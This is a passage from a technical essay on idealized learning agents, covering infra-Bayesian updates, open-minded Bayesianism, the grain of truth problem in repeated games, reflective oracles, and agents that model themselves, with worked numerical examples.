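which can be anything from 0 to 2/3. In the worst case it is 0, so the second bit is a coin toss and staking is worth only 1.5. The agent then keeps its 2 units. If the first bit is 0, the same thing happens with $p = 1$ as the worst case. The agent plans to stake but changes its mind whatever it sees, although $R$ puts no constraint on the first bit.

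Kosoy and Appel's update prevents this by storing two things for each member of the set. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write them as a pair $(\lambda\mu, b)$. Here $\mu$ is a probability distribution, $\lambda$ scales it, and $b$ is a constant that the agent adds to the expected reward. An observation changes the pair to

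$$\big(\lambda\mu L,\;\; b + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[(1-L)\,g]\big),$$

where $L$ is 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for the rest, and $g$ is the reward from the agent's plan. The scaled distribution records how probable the observation was, and the constant records the reward the agent expected from the possibilities it has now ruled out.

The table gives the values after the first bit is 1, for an agent that would also have staked if that bit had been 0. In each sum, the first number comes from the outcomes that are still possible, and the second is the constant.

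| Choice | If $p=0$ | If $p=1$ | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake | 0.375 + 1.875 = 2.25 | 1.875 + 0.375 = 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Keep | 0.5 + 1.875 = 2.375 | 1.5 + 0.375 = 1.875 | 1.875 |

The agent therefore places the stake, as it planned. Rescaling the whole set at the end does not change the order of the choices. If every hypothesis contains only one distribution, the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published an equivalent rule in economics in 1993.

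Because of this consistency, the right choice depends partly on what the agent would have done in a situation that never arose. If it would have kept its units after a 0, then after a 1 staking them is worth 1.875 in the worst case and keeping them is worth 2, so it should keep them.

### Closed sets and refutable rules

An agent that represents $R$ as a set can test this hypothesis without having an opinion about the digits it can't calculate. It can represent the claim that a box is an arbitration oracle in the same way, leaving open the answers about programs that never stop. Kosoy points out that such hypotheses also combine easily. If the agent later finds a rule for every third odd bit, the distributions that belong to both sets obey both rules.

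Requiring the sets to be closed enforces part of the testability criterion. A closed set contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. A rule that allows some streams and forbids others corresponds to the set of all distributions under which the stream is allowed with probability 1. This set is closed exactly when every forbidden stream breaks the rule at some finite point, which means that some method can refute the rule with certainty.

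The claim that the odd bits follow no computable rule fails this condition, because any finite run of bits can continue in a computable or an uncomputable way. Adding all the missing limits turns the claim into the set of all distributions, which no observation can count against. The agent can therefore hold $R$ without being able to represent the claim that the odd bits are uncomputable. But the condition also excludes some testable hypotheses. For example, adding the limits to "Red shows infinitely often" gives the set of all distributions, although a program can refute that hypothesis in the limit.

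### What the agent gives up

An agent that holds only $R$ will never buy a ticket on an odd bit, even if the last thousand odd bits were all 1. It needs further hypotheses to exploit such patterns. If the true environment belongs to one of the agent's sets, the agent can expect to learn from that hypothesis at most how to get the reward the set guarantees.

Planning for the worst can also keep the agent from experimenting. If a single set contains both the safe lever and the trap, pulling has a worst case of 0 and leaving the lever alone gives 0.6, so the agent never pulls. One reader of Kosoy and Appel's work suggested trying other rules for decisions under ambiguity. Leonid Hurwicz's rule mixes the worst case with the best. Leonard Savage's rule minimizes the largest possible regret, and an agent that followed it would pull the lever with probability 0.4. Designers who keep the worst-case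 rule can give the two possibilities separate weights, but that requires the probabilities that sets were meant to avoid.

The agent also can't report a single probability for the next odd bit, since $R$ allows everything from 0 to 1. That range is little help to people who want to use its forecasts to make decisions.

Calculation is also harder. Aryal and colleagues store only the corners of each set, because the worst case always lies at a corner. But if $n$ odd bits are completely open, the set has $2^n$ corners, or about a billion for 30 bits, unless the problem's structure allows a shortcut. Their program, which they describe as the first proof of concept, handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. In a test with Knightian uncertainty, it had lower worst-case regret than ordinary reinforcement learning agents. This is encouraging but not very surprising,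 since the program plans for the worst case and the other agents don't.

The theory has advanced further than the software. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) gives upper and lower bounds on regret for repeated choices between options whose results follow imprecise hypotheses. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes hypotheses that specify a recommended action in each state and leave the results of all other actions open. The only requirement for the recommended action is that the expected reward plus a score for the next state reach a certain level. An agent could use such a hypothesis to find a good action without modelling the rest of its environment.

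Some critics doubt that the complexity of the world is such a problem for ordinary learners. They argue that an agent can easily tell apart two hypotheses that are both very hard to calculate, if it can work out their predictions in one case where they disagree. On this view, learning depends on how varied the class of hypotheses is. Kosoy accepts this but considers such examples contrived. She thinks it extremely implausible that designers could specify a class that an agent can feasibly learn and that contains an exact description of the universe.

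### Adding hypotheses as they occur to someone

Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn proposed a different answer in 2016. Their open-minded Bayesian agent starts with a few explicit hypotheses and a catch-all for everything nobody has thought of yet. When someone proposes a new theory, the agent splits it off from the catch-all and keeps the ratios between the older hypotheses' probabilities unchanged. The catch-all is a set of probability assignments, so it leaves some probabilities open, much as an infra-Bayesian hypothesis does.

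Sterkenburg and De Heide show in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) that this proposal loses the usual guarantee of merging with the true hypothesis. Merging can fail because someone can keep proposing new theories made to fit the data. Suppose the agent has seen 20 tosses of a fair coin. Someone proposes that the coin was bound to produce exactly those 20 results and will land heads from now on. This theory gives the data probability 1, while the fair-coin hypothesis gives them about one in a million. Even at prior odds of 1 to 1,000, the new theory is now ahead by about 1,000 to 1. The next tail refutes it, but by then someone can propose another theory of the same kind.

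They correct this by crediting a new hypothesis with only the probability that the agent had given to the old data, and by limiting the prior weights of new hypotheses. The theory in the example then stays at odds of 1 to 1,000 and has to predict ten new tosses correctly to become about as probable as the fair coin. This restores a version of the guarantee, but a good new theory gets no credit for explaining what the agent has already seen.

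On the device's stream, an open-minded agent could add the rule for the even bits as soon as someone noticed it. But every explicit hypothesis must also assign probabilities to the odd bits. The guarantee applies only if someone eventually proposes the true hypothesis, and nobody can calculate that hypothesis's predictions for this stream.

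## Another agent as powerful as oneself

An agent may well meet another agent that learns and plans as it does. To predict the other agent's moves, it needs hypotheses about how that agent chooses them. Suppose both are Bayesian and each mixes over all computable opponents. The mixtures aren't computable, and in general neither are the policies that maximize reward under them, so each agent falls outside the other's prior. This is a stronger practical reason to admit uncomputable hypotheses than the omega-emitting orbs and sealed boxes give, because it requires no strange physics.

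The game of matching pennies shows the difficulty. Two agents, Mia and Dan, each show heads or tails at the same moment. Mia wins the round if the pennies match, and Dan wins if they differ. They know the rules and play forever. Suppose neither randomizes, and each gives the other's actual policy some weight in the prior. By the merging theorem, each comes to predict the other's moves almost perfectly, and so wins nearly every round. Since only one of them can win a round, at least one of these assumptions must be false.

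### The grain of truth problem

Adding the missing policy to the prior doesn't help. Suppose Dan gives heads a probability of $(k+1)/(n+2)$ after Mia has shown $k$ heads in $n$ rounds, and he shows whichever side he thinks she is less likely to show, or tails if the two are equally likely. If Mia knew this policy from the start, she would match it every time, and her pennies would alternate between tails and heads. Dan could then add alternation to his prior and start winning, but this would change his policy, so Mia's prior would no longer contain it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop in general terms. To end it, the two agents need a class of policies that already contains the best responses of agents with priors over that class.

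A player's prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to the strategies the opponents actually use. Kalai and Lehrer (1993) studied infinitely repeated games in which all players know their own payoffs and see every move. They showed that Bayesian players with a grain of truth end up playing almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium, where each strategy is a best response to the others. It was hard to find a large class of strategies that guarantees a grain of truth. According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), it took 22 years to find a non-trivial one.

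It is easy to find a small class of strategies that contains a best response to every mixture of its members, but a small addition to the class can destroy this property. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting always gives a higher payoff in that round, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Consider the strategies that cooperate until a fixed round or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on. The best response to any mixture of these strategies is also in the class. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that this is no longer true after adding tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move.

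Several results suggested that no large class could work. John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that certain natural requirements on a class contradict one another. Dean Foster and Peyton Young argued in 2001 that a rational player randomizes only when two moves are worth exactly the same. If we add a tiny random amount to every payoff in matching pennies, an exact tie has probability zero, so the players never randomize. This leads back to the contradiction between Mia and Dan.

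### An oracle that may answer at random

The solution uses reflective oracles, which Benya Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. Kusum gives every program in the Solomonoff prior access to such an oracle. Each query is about whether a machine $T$, which may toss coins, outputs 1 on an input $x$ with a probability greater than some fraction $p$. While it runs, $T$ may query the same oracle, even about itself.

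Let $\lambda(1)$ and $\lambda(0)$ be the probabilities that $T$ outputs 1 and 0. The oracle is reflective if it follows two rules for every query:

$$\lambda(1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; \text{it answers yes}, \qquad \lambda(0) > 1-p \;\Rightarrow\; \text{it answers no}.$$

In all other cases it may give either answer or choose at random.

This freedom prevents the usual contradiction. Consider a machine that asks whether it outputs 1 with a probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A definite yes would make the machine always output 0, and a definite no would make it always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. If the oracle instead answers yes with probability $q$, the machine outputs 1 with probability $1-q$. Unless $1-q$ is exactly one half, the oracle must give a definite answer, so only $q = \tfrac12$ is consistent. If the machine asked about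 a threshold of 0.8, the oracle would have to answer yes with probability 0.2.

The oracle also has some freedom if a machine may run forever. Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.2 and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer yes for thresholds below 0.5 and no for thresholds above 0.8. Wyeth and colleagues require it to choose a single cutoff between these values, such as 0.6, and to answer as if the machine output 1 with that probability. A program can find the cutoff to any precision by repeatedly asking about a threshold and halving the remaining range. Every machine thus gets output probabilities that sum to 1, even if it sometimes runs forever.

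But the circularity remains, because the oracle's answers determine what the machines do, which in turn determines which answers are allowed. Given any proposed list of answer probabilities, we can run the machines with it and see which lists the two rules then allow. The oracle is reflective if its own list is among them. For the machine that contradicts the oracle, the rules allow only 1 if the proposed probability is below one half, only 0 if it is above one half, and anything from 0 to 1 if it is exactly one half. One half is therefore an allowed answer when it is the one proposed. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some list is allowed in this way for all queries at once.

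That proof doesn't show how to find the list, but Leike and colleagues give a program that approaches one. At stage $k$ it considers the first $k$ queries, allows only probabilities that are multiples of $2^{-k}$, and runs each machine for $k$ steps. If the proposed answers already break a rule, it tries others, going back to earlier stages if necessary. Each stage has only finitely many proposals, so the program returns to it only finitely often, and every answer converges. This makes the oracle limit-computable, though nobody can tell how close an estimate is to its final value.

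No single method can solve the halting problem with every reflective oracle. If one could, it would work with the limit-computable oracle. A machine could then use it to work out the oracle's answer about the machine itself, without making that query, and do the opposite. The machine's output would involve no chance, so the oracle couldn't avoid the contradiction by randomizing.

### A class that contains its own best responses

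The policies that machines can produce with one fixed reflective oracle form a class that contains every computable policy. A program can list this class, because the oracle fills in the missing probabilities of machines that don't stop. A machine can also mix over the whole class by using the oracle to find each member's probabilities. For prior weights that can only be approximated from below, as in the Solomonoff prior, Wyeth and colleagues construct a member of the class that gives every sequence of moves at least a fixed fraction of the probability any other member gives it.

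A Bayesian agent must also choose the best action, which an ordinary program may never settle on if two actions tie, as with AIXI. Let $V(\alpha)$ and $V(\beta)$ be the values of two actions on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent describes a machine that outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac12\big(V(\alpha) - V(\beta) + 1\big)$$

and asks the oracle whether this exceeds one half. If the values are 0.6 and 0.4, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle answers yes and the agent chooses $\alpha$. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, but then either choice is optimal. So the best response to a mixture over the class is also in the class. With the limit-computable oracle, the whole class is limit-computable, unlike the exactly optimal policy for AIXI in general.

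Suppose Mia and Dan play matching pennies, where Mia wins if the pennies match and Dan wins if they differ. Each knows the other's program, and each program uses the oracle to find the best reply to the other. If Dan favoured heads even slightly, Mia would always show heads, and Dan would then always show tails. The only consistent outcome is that both show heads half the time. Neither has any reason to randomize, so the randomness comes from the oracle's answers to ties.

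The problem is more interesting when the agents have to learn each other's policies. The 2016 paper stated that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applied immediately to its class, but its main proof covered the different case where the agents don't know the game. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the earlier paper, now say that it did not fully formulate or prove a solution to the original problem, and they supply one. If each player is Bayesian and mixes over the class, then for any $\varepsilon$, with probability 1, there is a time after which play stays within $\varepsilon$ of what some approximate Nash equilibrium would produce. The players need to know the game, but they don't need to know that their opponents are Bayesian, which the 2016 paper had described as necessary. If Mia and Dan care mostly about the next round, they end up playing almost as if each were flipping a fair coin.

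Nachbar's result doesn't exclude this class because it requires that, for every randomized policy, the class contain a fixed one that only makes moves the randomized policy is reasonably likely to make. With a reflective oracle, some policy does the opposite in round $t$ of what machine number $t$ would do. Every fixed policy in the class is somewhere on the list of machines, so in some round it makes a move that this policy would not make. Foster and Young's argument fails because almost all real numbers can't be computed by any machine with the oracle, so players in this class can't have payoffs with arbitrary random amounts added. If matching on heads paid Mia 1.1 instead of 1, an exact tie would still be possible, with Dan showing heads about 48% of the time.

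A grain of truth isn't enough if the agents don't know the game. In an example from Leike and colleagues, Mia repeats heads, heads, tails forever and Dan always shows heads. Mia wins two rounds out of three, although either agent could win every round against the other's fixed pattern. With the dogmatic priors described earlier, both policies are Bayes-optimal, because each agent expects disaster if it tries anything else. Agents that use Thompson sampling avoid this. In any computable game, the probability that each is playing within $\varepsilon$ of the best response tends to 1, even if at first the agents don't know that the others exist, though they may still be wrong about moves that nobody makes.

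### Hypotheses that include the agent itself

An agent that is part of the world also needs hypotheses about itself. AIXI has no correct ones, because its policy is harder to compute than any environment in its prior. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines the most direct remedy, called joint AIXI, which uses one Solomonoff prior for the whole history, including actions.

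Joint AIXI can fail in a simple environment where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. For some uncomputable sequence of actions, the probability it gives the correct reward does not converge to 1. Lattimore and colleagues found the same failure in predicting the predictable bits of a sequence that also contains unpredictable ones. Here the agent's actions are the unpredictable bits. Ordinary AIXI avoids the failure by treating actions as given. Rescaling the forecasts to add up to 1 fixes joint AIXI in deterministic computable environments, but whether it works in random ones is still an open question. The proof of failure assumes an adversary chooses the actions, and joint AIXI itself might never choose them. With a reflective oracle, the agent's own policy is among its hypotheses, so there is no reason to expect adversarial actions. Wyeth and Hutter consider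 this an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, but its agent still has unlimited computing power, and they can't say how it would treat improvements to itself.

An agent that predicts its own actions can use them as evidence about its hypotheses. Suppose two hypotheses agree about what follows every action, but one gives a 90% chance that the agent will show heads and the other gives 50%. In the standard framework they are interaction-equivalent, because hypotheses don't assign probabilities to actions. Each time joint AIXI shows heads, however, its odds shift by a factor of 1.8 towards the first hypothesis. Merging the two would leave its predictions of the environment unchanged but make its predictions of its own actions less accurate.

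Meulemans and colleagues build a theory on such hypotheses, which they call universes. Each universe describes the agent and its surroundings together. An agent can therefore treat its own choice as evidence about what a similar agent will do. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma each agent gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and that if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. If the agent thinks the other will make the same choice with probability $s$, it expects $3s$ from cooperating and $5-4s$ from defecting, so it cooperates when $s$ is above about 0.71. A prior that favours short programs makes such similarity more likely, because a universe with two copies of one agent has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents.

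An agent that models others as powerful as itself needs a hypothesis class that includes every computable universe and universes containing agents like itself. Meulemans and colleagues regard any other addition as a drawback and want no more uncomputability than this requires. One of their solutions uses reflective oracles, but they object that such an oracle assigns arbitrary outputs to machines that never stop. Their alternative, the reflective universal inductor, answers queries only about the forecasts of a mixture over machines that can query the inductor itself. When a machine never stops, the inductor leaves the missing probability out of the mixture. But all agents must share one prior, and each can make only a limited number of queries per action, which limits how many steps ahead it can plan.

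Another way to include the agent is Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023. It learns to predict its own later actions and chooses the best next action given that prediction. The argument that it learns to act optimally requires its policy to belong to the class it mixes over, and Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to construct such a class. The argument also requires a condition on how the agent values actions it would not normally take, and Meulemans and colleagues report that Solomonoff mixtures violate it.

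### Testing whether an opponent is rational

Mia observes only heads or tails, so Dan gives her ordinary finite observations. Suppose his pennies have looked like coin tosses for a long time, either because he tosses a coin or because he is a Bayesian who has reached equilibrium with her. As long as she keeps randomizing, the two hypotheses predict almost the same moves, but she can test them by showing heads every time. A coin would show tails in half of the rounds, whereas a learner would soon show tails in every round. Ten tails in a row would favour the learner by about 1,000 to 1. If Dan is tossing a coin, Mia loses nothing by running the test, since she wins half of the rounds whatever she does.

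This meets the weakest form of the testability criterion, but it shows only that Dan learns. The simple rule $(k+1)/(n+2)$ would also lead him to show tails, and any finite record of his moves fits some computable policy. If his exact policy fixed every move and produced an uncomputable sequence, then by Kelly and Schulte's theorem no program could decide in the limit whether he was following it. A program could still refute the policy in the limit if it were limit-computable, as the halting function is. The theorem does not cover policies that randomize, nor does it provide a way to confirm them.

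Vaguer claims about Dan are easier to state but exclude very little. If he doesn't know the game, almost any computable policy that earns a little reward is optimal under some dogmatic prior, so seeing him play badly doesn't rule out that he is Bayes-optimal. The claim that he uses some reflective oracle excludes nothing. Wyeth and colleagues show that whatever probabilities we assign to his moves, a machine with some reflective oracle can produce them, because the oracle can assign those probabilities to a machine that never stops.

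The hypothesis therefore has to specify both his prior and his oracle. If Mia has the same oracle, she can calculate what the hypothesis predicts, and if it is true and in her prior, her forecasts merge with his actual probabilities. A tester with an oracle can gather evidence that a computable tester can't, so these hypotheses fit the middle form of the criterion better than the strong one. However, Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify the assumption that all players share one oracle. They suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind.

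A computable Mia loses less than this suggests by leaving out uncomputable opponents, because the regret bound already ensures that the Solomonoff prior forecasts Dan's moves about as well as any computable method, whether or not he is computable. She does lose the guarantee that her forecasts approach his true probabilities, on which Kalai and Lehrer's theorem depends. Real opponents are computable, but limited time creates the same problem, because an agent that mixes over every opponent that needs up to a second per move will itself need more than a second. An oracle in the prior is therefore best understood as an idealized way to represent an equal, and including one doesn't commit the designers to believing that any oracle exists.

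### Refutation and self-reference

Reflective oracles inspired Taylor's definition of the arbitration oracle, which must return the output of any program that stops. In the discussion that followed, she noted that the strongest kind of oracle that a tester can refute also appears to be the strongest that can consistently apply to itself, provided its answers are allowed to be random. She suggested this might not be a coincidence.

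We can turn either oracle into the other. To get an arbitration oracle from a reflective one, we take any program that uses neither coins nor the oracle, ask the reflective oracle whether the program outputs 1 with probability above one half, and record the answer. The answer must be yes if the program outputs 1 and no if it outputs 0. If the program never stops, either answer is allowed.

The search by Leike and colleagues also shows that an arbitration oracle can be used to get the answers of a reflective oracle to any precision. A program can reject any endless series of proposals that breaks a rule at some stage. An arbitration oracle can find a member of any non-empty set whose non-members a program can reject in this way, so we could use it to follow the search without ever backtracking. The two oracles therefore have the same guaranteed power.

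Arbitration oracles and reflective oracles are connected because both definitions leave some answers open. An arbitration oracle may answer either way about programs that never stop, so a tester can find any mistake it makes. The same freedom, along with random answers at the threshold, lets a reflective oracle answer queries about machines built to contradict it. A halting oracle lacks this freedom, so if programs could query it about themselves, one of them would contradict it.

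Taylor's remark applies only to what every reflective oracle can do. A particular oracle can be far more powerful, because its answers about machines that never stop could encode solutions to the halting problem, or to much harder problems, without breaking either rule. A tester that checked only those rules would have no reason to reject such an oracle and couldn't find out what the answers those rules leave open meant.
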